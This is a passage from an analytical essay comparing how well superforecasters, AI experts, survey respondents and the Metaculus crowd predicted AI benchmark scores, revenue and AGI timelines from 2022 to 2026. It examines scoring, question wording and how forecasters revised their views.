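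Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at the start of 2025, by which time the best score had reached 94.8%.

### The probabilities each group gave to what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results, including one on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

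| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. For the Olympiad, the experts' forecast was close to Christiano's figure of just under 8%, and the superforecasters' forecast was far below both his and Yudkowsky's.

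Both groups did badly by Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 10% for an event that happens scores 0.9², or 0.81, and a forecast of 25% scores 0.75², or about 0.56. The experts beat the superforecasters by about 0.25, but their score was still more than double the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have got by answering 50%. A gap that size between the two groups on four of the 38 questions would change the average score by less than 0.03.

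The two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within chance. However, the experts did better on all four AI questions, so the overall result could obscure an effect of subject knowledge.

Likelihood ratios make the experts' advantage on AI look more impressive. The experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, an observer who had trusted both groups equally on AI should now favor the experts by about 3 to 1. If the results were independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

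The Olympiad result in particular depended partly on the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems AI solved were no harder than problems it could already solve. If the exam had included one more hard problem, AI would have missed gold and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked excellent.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which put their forecasts closer to the results on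 AI but further from them on climate technology. Their better record on AI could come from knowing more about it, or from the optimism that people tend to have about a technology they have chosen to work on, which happened to be right for AI.

Later evidence slightly favors the first explanation. Todd found the same order in forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, with superforecasters underestimating progress by more than AI experts did. However, progress was also fast in this period, so optimists would have done well whatever they knew.

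Participants stopped revising these tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so we can't use the 2025 scores to judge how well anyone updated afterwards.

### Pooled forecasts and simple rules

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because people's errors partly cancel when some are too high and others too low. This gain was far larger than the difference between experts and superforecasters, so for most questions the number of people asked mattered more than which group they came from.

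Combining forecasts doesn't cancel errors that all the forecasters share. Suppose five forecasters give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and it happens. The median forecast, 10%, gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 average of the five individual scores, because the median doesn't reflect how high the 60% forecast was. The mean forecast, about 19%, scores 0.65. Because the Brier score squares the error, the mean forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores. The choice between mean and median matters for AI questions, where the typical forecast was too low and only a minority of forecasters did better.

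Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. There is weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors both rules. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done very badly, since it would have predicted that MATH scores would stay at 50%. Both superforecasters and experts did comfortably beat a comparison group of educated members of the public.

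Both groups settled on a forecast of roughly $100 million to $180 million for the most expensive AI training run in 2030. The experts had started with much higher figures but lowered them after a discussion in which some participants argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years, and others that companies were cutting back or would run out of training data. Cotra thought in 2023 that the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. On her view, the discussion moved the better-informed group in the wrong direction, though the question won't resolve until 2030.

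### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would help to settle who was right about the long-run ones. Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters about the long-run threats, especially AI. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had all leaned the same way on AI risk, that would have been a reason to favour their view.

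The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The lack of a significant correlation is only weak evidence that skill and views of risk are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be significant at the usual level. A score based on 38 questions, many of them about things that were never likely to happen, is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise shrinks correlations. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up on average as 0.15, and would fall short of significance about half the time. The questions cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons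 as well as AI, and someone's accuracy about hydrogen may reveal little about their judgement of AI.

Better data might not do much to narrow disagreement about AI risk, because a risk forecast combines the chance that very advanced AI arrives with the chance of catastrophe if it does. For example, a superforecaster might put the first at 50% and the second at 1%, for a total of 0.5%, while an expert puts them at 80% and 10%, for a total of 8%. Benchmark results bear mainly on the first number. Even if they convinced the superforecaster that advanced AI was certain to come, the superforecaster's total would rise only to 1%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the second number, and no question that has resolved so far tests it.

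*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identified this difficulty before the tournament began. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and short-run questions that stand in for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A track record is therefore useful mainly for choosing between forecasters on questions similar to the ones it covers. The results favor the experts on the speed of AI progress over the next few years, though luck may explain some of their advantage. They give almost no reason to prefer either group on the chance of a catastrophe this century, so readers have to judge the arguments directly.

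The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91) if he hasn't, because both groups expected that outcome.

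## Yearly forecasts and a standing expert panel, 2024 to 2026

Forecasters who make predictions for the coming December find out within a year where they went wrong, so they can apply the lesson to their next forecasts much sooner than with questions that resolve in 2030. Several people and groups have made such forecasts since late 2024, and since June 2025 a standing panel of experts has answered new questions about AI almost every month.

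### The survey for 2025

AI Digest (2025), a website about AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on what would happen by the end of 2025. It got 421 respondents, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, whereas AI Impacts' 2023 survey had forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

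| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

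A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the starting code, and 1 matches human experts. The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and newer models that nobody tested might have done better. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Respondents had argued that AI companies train hard for that benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and can't fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

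The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking competitions looks dangerous. AI Digest also gave an outdated starting score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, and the same rise from 45% would have given 72%, halving the error.

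An old starting figure also contributed to the largest miss. AI Digest asked respondents to forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Respondents had seen a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so the median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. But OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The same growth from the right figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8 times in a year, which hardly anyone expected, even in a group this optimistic about AI.

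Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early 2025 AI Digest expected to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but Epoch AI counted it as a yes in a later review. If the question is included, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score improves to 0.14 if the question is left out.

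Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a year of benchmark results gave little reason to prefer either group's view of HLMI.

### How forecasts moved after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open. o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had responded by then. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

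Some of that increase took no judgement, because the question asked for the best score by the end of 2025, and that couldn't be lower than the 24% o3 had already reached. Later respondents had to judge only how much further the record would rise. The median of all the answers was 40%, and a combined median always lies between the medians of its groups, so the later group's median must have been at least 40%. That is a forecast of a further rise of at least 16 points, and the score rose by 17.

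The accurate median for FrontierMath therefore combines forecasts from one group that were much too low with forecasts from another that were about right or too high. Comparing the groups shows how much a forecast for a whole year can depend on the week it was made. It doesn't show how any individual revised their forecast, because each of AI Digest's respondents answered only once.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

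Cotra answered the survey on 13 December, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and finished third of the 421 respondents. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She was much too pessimistic about revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

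Cotra first thought her revenue forecast was wrong because she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which did come out near $17 billion. She then realised that she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so the misreading made no difference.

For the end of 2026, she forecast annualized revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, which would be about $150 billion, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also forecast that AI would score about 80% on FrontierMath, and it had reached 94% by September.

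Cotra also listed ten tasks that she thought AI couldn't yet do. She gave about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August, in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she graded them early:

| | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a complex new game | Not done |
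| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

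Cotra marked the journal paper this way because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions but might not be able to explain its proofs well enough to publish them. She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

The count alone doesn't show that. If the chance of success were spread evenly over the year, her probabilities would imply about 3.8 of the ten tasks done by mid-August. Between two and four were done, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases. Her conclusion also requires assuming that most successes should come late in the year, when models are better. That is plausible, but ten tasks are too few to measure a difference in speed of 30% or 50%.

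In January Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI. In August she saw no need to raise such forecasts just because smaller milestones had come early. She had chosen those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make tasks easier for AI. Early success at Pokémon is quite likely even if AI can't run a research laboratory, so it is only weak evidence for full automation.

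### Intervals that are too narrow

Most people give narrower ranges than Cotra did. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For quantities, he asked for 90% intervals, or ranges that readers were 90% sure would contain the answer. Before any of the questions had resolved, Carlini (2025) found that the readers were overconfident.

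One question asked what share of the human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Whatever happens, at most half of the respondents' intervals can contain the result. This can happen when intervals are narrow and cover different ranges. If four people answer 10–30%, 40–60%, 70–90% and 0–100%, any result falls inside at most two of the four intervals, far short of the 90% that should contain it. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who expected language models to come to nothing.

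Some readers gave a range as narrow as $300–500 billion for the value of the leading AI companies. Carlini approved of one reader's much wider range, $2 billion to $20 trillion. Other readers were probably wrong on the day they answered, because their highest guess for the programming contest was below the median contestant, a level that Carlini thinks existing models had already reached.

Carlini's readers volunteered and earned nothing for accuracy, so better-motivated forecasters may do better. But narrow intervals also make it hard to update well. If someone gives almost no probability to a score above 50% and the score turns out to be 60%, they have to either change their view completely or find a reason to dismiss the result.

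### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's design and first three waves of questions. *Introducing LEAP* lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and a sample of the American public.

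The institute looked for experts whom a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. It pays them to take part and rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. For most quantities, participants give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, so the institute can check their confidence as well as their central forecast.

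Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's expanded lists joined, though others joined on colleagues' recommendations. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as how excited people are about AI.

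The four kinds of expert gave similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 7.8% showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. By contrast, in older public predictions, AGI researchers gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, perhaps because the people in that earlier data had chosen to make predictions in public.

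Within each group, however, people disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's stated uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. The spread of the combined forecasts is therefore about 40% wider than that of a typical expert's own forecast. An expert who thought their colleagues were just as likely to be right should have given a range that wide, so this is a milder form of the problem Carlini found.

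### The disputed scenario question

Murphy and colleagues' best-known result was that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The result attracted attention because it seemed to show what experts thought of company leaders' predictions.

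Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the survey question hadn't asked for this probability. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. One reader compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

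Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. They expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. On average, they should expect a share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. But the most likely share is 10%, and if they misread the question as asking for their own probability of rapid progress, they would answer 20%. A panelist who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but thinks a quarter of their colleagues will say it was, would answer 25%.

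The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The report is now accurate, but nobody knows which question each respondent was answering. The format has an advantage, because the institute can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. But the 23% shouldn't serve as a starting probability for measuring later changes of mind, though the panel's other questions don't depend on it.

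### Forecasts that AI overtook within months

Several of the panel's long-range forecasts have already been tested, because AI reached the forecast level years early.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
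| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 60% chance | Apparently solved in September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, looks like the experts' worst miss. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, the level forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. With so few problems, a system that scores 33% could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast was too low, but the rise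 from 7% to 33% is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it appears.

The 60% forecast for a Millennium Prize problem was correctly above 50%, but most of that probability was for later years. If it is spread evenly over the period to 2040, the chance in the first year is only about 6%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, which is at least 2.7 times the probability given by the lowest quarter, who all gave 30% or less.

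The time-horizon forecast is the most informative because the panel made it in spring 2026, with plenty of recent evidence. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that any AI system completed with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

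A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling every 216 days, almost exactly the historical rate of about 210 days, which was measured on the 50% horizon. At the faster rate METR had estimated for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, the horizon would reach nearly 11 hours. The typical panelist's central forecast therefore followed the old trend. Panelists may still have given the new trend substantial weight, since someone who gives the old trend a 60% chance and the new one 40% will have a median close to the old trend. But after two years of faster growth, even 60% for the old trend was probably too high.

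The panelists also expected progress to slow afterwards. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' forecast implies roughly three years per doubling.

### Whether the panel revised enough

The panel's main advantage over the AI Impacts surveys is that the institute can ask the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute first did this in the eighth wave, described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is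 one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level, and the institute used these to calculate their expected level.

| Expected level, same people both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap between them. Their larger update is encouraging because they had started lower and had, at other times, underestimated AI by more than the experts had.

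Small revisions on this scale can reflect moderate changes of mind. Suppose a panelist gives a 30% chance to a fast world with an expected level of 9 and a 70% chance to a slow world with an expected level of 7.4, for an overall expected level of 7.88. To raise that by 0.20, they would have to increase the chance of the fast world to about 42%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.7. A rise of 0.39 takes a ratio of about 2.8.

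Those ratios are not obviously too small given what the panel knew in May 2026. The largest misses, on FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize problem, became clear only in September. The question was also about society in 2040, and someone who already expected AI to master hard mathematics by 2030 would have little reason to change their forecast for 2040 on learning that it will happen in 2026. AI had also not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth, which is slight evidence against the highest levels. The time-horizon forecasts are better evidence that panelists revised too little, because they concern the near future and a quantity the panelists could look up.

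The same data show that individual panelists changed their answers too much. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, so the average squared change was at least 0.26. Under Augenblick and Rabin's rule, the squared changes in a rational person's forecast up to 2040 should on average add up to the variance of their initial forecast. A rough calculation from the experts' average probabilities in 2025 gives a variance of about 1.7, and a typical individual's would be lower. If news arrived at a steady pace, about 5% of that total, or 0.09, would be expected in nine months, and the panelists' actual movement was at least three times as large.

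News can't easily explain this, because roughly 40 people raised their answers by a large amount and 29 lowered theirs by a large amount over the same nine months. Most likely, many of them had no firm view and couldn't remember their first answer. This noise largely cancels out in the average, so the average shifts of 0.20 and 0.39 are more reliable than any one panelist's change.

In the same wave, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

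Quoting 2050 without the 20% chance of no AGI this century makes the experts look more confident than they were. With that chance included, the overall probability of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057. This is ten years later than the 2047 that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2023 for HLMI, a harder milestone because it includes physical work. The people and the questions differ, so the gap does not show that forecasts moved later. But in spring 2026 there was no sign that a wider group of experts expected AGI much sooner than machine-learning researchers had in 2023.

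### Todd's scoring of the panel

In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts with results. The experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters had underestimated it even more. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

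One of the misses is easier to explain, because the panelists were given a starting figure that was too low. Most of them thought that AI would assist with 4% of work in the United States by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The institute had told them that the share was 2% in late 2024, so they were expecting it to double. Murphy and colleagues later replaced the 2% with 4.1% after the source revised its estimate. Doubling the corrected figure would have given about 8%, which is too high. As with Cybench and AI revenue in the 2025 survey, some of the apparent forecasting error came from a wrong estimate of the current level.

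Todd's own forecasts were higher than most, but his forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were still much too low. He mainly blames his doubts about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but progress stayed on the fast trend. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected his mistakes about the trend and how benchmark scores rise.

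Forecasting halfway between two equally likely trends can be reasonable because it limits the worst error. The forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues, though, so its range has to include both. Todd forecast an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9. In terms of ratios, 6 hours is almost exactly halfway between the old trend's 3.5 hours and the new trend's 11, but his range includes neither. He wrote in October that the forecast seemed on track.

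Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes them look too slow. If a benchmark score or time horizon has already passed the level forecast for December, the forecast is certainly too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 is still open, and he says it is his only forecast that might turn out to be too optimistic.

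## Crowd forecasts that are updated continuously

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time until a question closes, whereas members of the expert panel waited nine months to be asked the same question again. The site has therefore recorded opinion about AGI through every major model release since 2020. But people join and leave, so the crowd's forecast can change even if no one changes their mind.

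### How Metaculus combines forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes a median of people's current probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts. For a date, it blends everyone's probability curves and reports the date at which the blended curve reaches 50%. To set the weights, it numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and weights forecast n in proportion to e^√n. About half the weight goes to the newest five of 20 forecasts, or to the newest 60 of 1,900, which is roughly the number on the main AGI question.

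A forecast made in 2022 and never updated still counts toward the average, but on a busy question newer forecasts soon outweigh it. The formula then creates a different problem, because a few dozen recent forecasters can largely determine the date. If a striking new model draws enthusiasts to the page, the date could move by years even if 1,800 earlier forecasters don't change their answers.

The crowd forecast can also change when someone withdraws, even if nobody has learned anything new. In an example from the site's FAQ, three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the crowd forecast is 60%. When the person who said 60% withdraws, the forecast falls to 50%.

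### What the two AGI questions require

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when a single AI system would pass four tests. Seven months later, Barnett (2020) set four harder tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes both sets of criteria.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
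| Conversation | Pass a Turing test (convince judges that it is human) good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to unmask it |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences | 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Problem-solving | Beat 75% of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
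| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the general definition as too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too lenient because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, as AI did in September 2026, doesn't satisfy any of the eight conditions.

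The choice of question has a large effect on the date. In spring 2022 the crowd's two medians were almost 15 years apart. A third question asks directly for the number of months between the two kinds of AI, and its answer has never matched the gap between the medians:

| | Gap between the two medians | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest comparison | 57 months | 26 months |
| October 2025 | 68 months | 33 months |
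| Second half of 2026 | 38 months | 28 months |

The title of the third question refers to "superintelligent" AI, but *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* confirms that the question used the same definition as the general question. If forecasters took the title literally, they should have given a longer gap, which makes the short gap even odder.

One reader pointed out that the gap between two median dates can differ from the median wait. Suppose there are three equally likely futures. Weakly general AI arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2034, and general AI follows one, ten or one year later, in 2028, 2038 or 2035. The median dates are 2028 and 2035, seven years apart, but the median wait is one year. A consistent forecaster could therefore give all three medians. The crowds also differ, since only 357 people have answered the question about the wait, compared with about 1,900 for the date of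 general AI. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning, but anyone who estimates the wait by subtracting one median date from the other may be wrong by years.

### The date since 2020

In the table below, the figures for 2020 and 2021 come from a comment on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. Those for January 2022 and June 2025 come from Caviola and Saad (2025), *Futures with Digital Minds*, and those for spring 2022 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The date from February 2026 is recorded in Longterm Wiki's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and the rest come from Metaculus itself.

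| When | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| January 2022 | 2055 | |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| December 2024 | | December 2026 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | |
| June 2025 | 2033 | |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| June 2026 | | June 2028 |
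| Between July and October 2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 |

In August 2020, when the question was only days old, the forecast date for general AI was about the same as in spring 2023. In between, it moved about 25 years later and then 25 years earlier. Accounts of the 2020 forecast also conflict. Sarma and colleagues put that year's median at about 2070, and 80,000 Hours similarly describes it as 50 years away. The often-quoted fall of almost forty years since 2020 therefore depends on which point in 2020 is used as the start.

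The decline after spring 2022 is better documented. The Decoder attributed it to recent progress, especially in language models, and published its report just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. But GPT-4 can't explain all of the decline, because the six-year drop in the post's title came earlier, when commenters were discussing Google's PaLM model and still waiting for GPT-4. Language models also had a surprisingly large effect on a question that requires a robot to build a model car. Either forecasters expected robotics to follow quickly, or many were forecasting AGI in some looser sense.

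Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a much less visible effect. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December. In February 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, only 18 months earlier than the median in spring 2023. By June it had moved later, to 2033.

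Part of the crowd's move to later dates in 2025 can be explained by time passing without general AI arriving. In February the crowd gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026. If that chance was spread evenly over the 20 months, about 15 percentage points of it had expired a year later, and rescaling the remaining probabilities would have moved the median to about 2032. But only about five points had expired by June 2025, enough to move the median by roughly half a year. The most obvious disappointment, GPT-5's modest time horizon, came in August, too late to explain the rest of the move by June. The median also did not return to 2030 after AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July.

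People who published their own forecasts moved the same way, which suggests that such a move isn't just the result of a change in membership. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* compares forecasters who gave at least two dated forecasts. During 2025, only Todd's forecast moved earlier, while several others, including Amodei's and Kokotajlo's, moved later. Every forecast revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The comparison mixes definitions of AGI, and its compiler had to guess some of the ranges, but the directions of the changes are probably reliable.

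Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed their own update in early 2026 mainly to AI agents improving at programming faster than expected over the previous three to five months. The Metaculus date had hardly moved by 26 February, when it was April 2033. Later that year it moved earlier, to November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. This forecast may predate September's Millennium Prize solution, so it may not reflect the crowd's reaction to it.

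The 2026 revision was moderate. In October 2025 the crowd's forecast implied roughly a 37% chance of general AI by November 2030, and that probability later rose to 50%. An increase of this size requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, or about 2 after allowing for the months that had passed without general AI. AI researchers revised their forecasts by about the same amount between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

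The forecast date for weakly general AI, by contrast, moved later in every reading between spring 2023 and June 2026, and the original median of January 2026 passed without the question resolving. One missed median is weak evidence, but this is a rare case in which forecasters may have expected AI too soon. However, the question resolves only if someone tests a single system on all four tasks and announces the result, and AI companies have little reason to test their systems on an Atari game from the 1980s.

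### Whether the crowd is slow to update

The writer Scott Alexander noticed that the crowd's forecast on a question about a war was falling almost every day. He suggested that old forecasts kept it high until enough new ones arrived. *Is Metaculus slow to update* tested this on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by correlating each day's change in the crowd's median with the next day's change. A positive correlation, or momentum, would suggest that the crowd updates slowly, as in Nordhaus's test.

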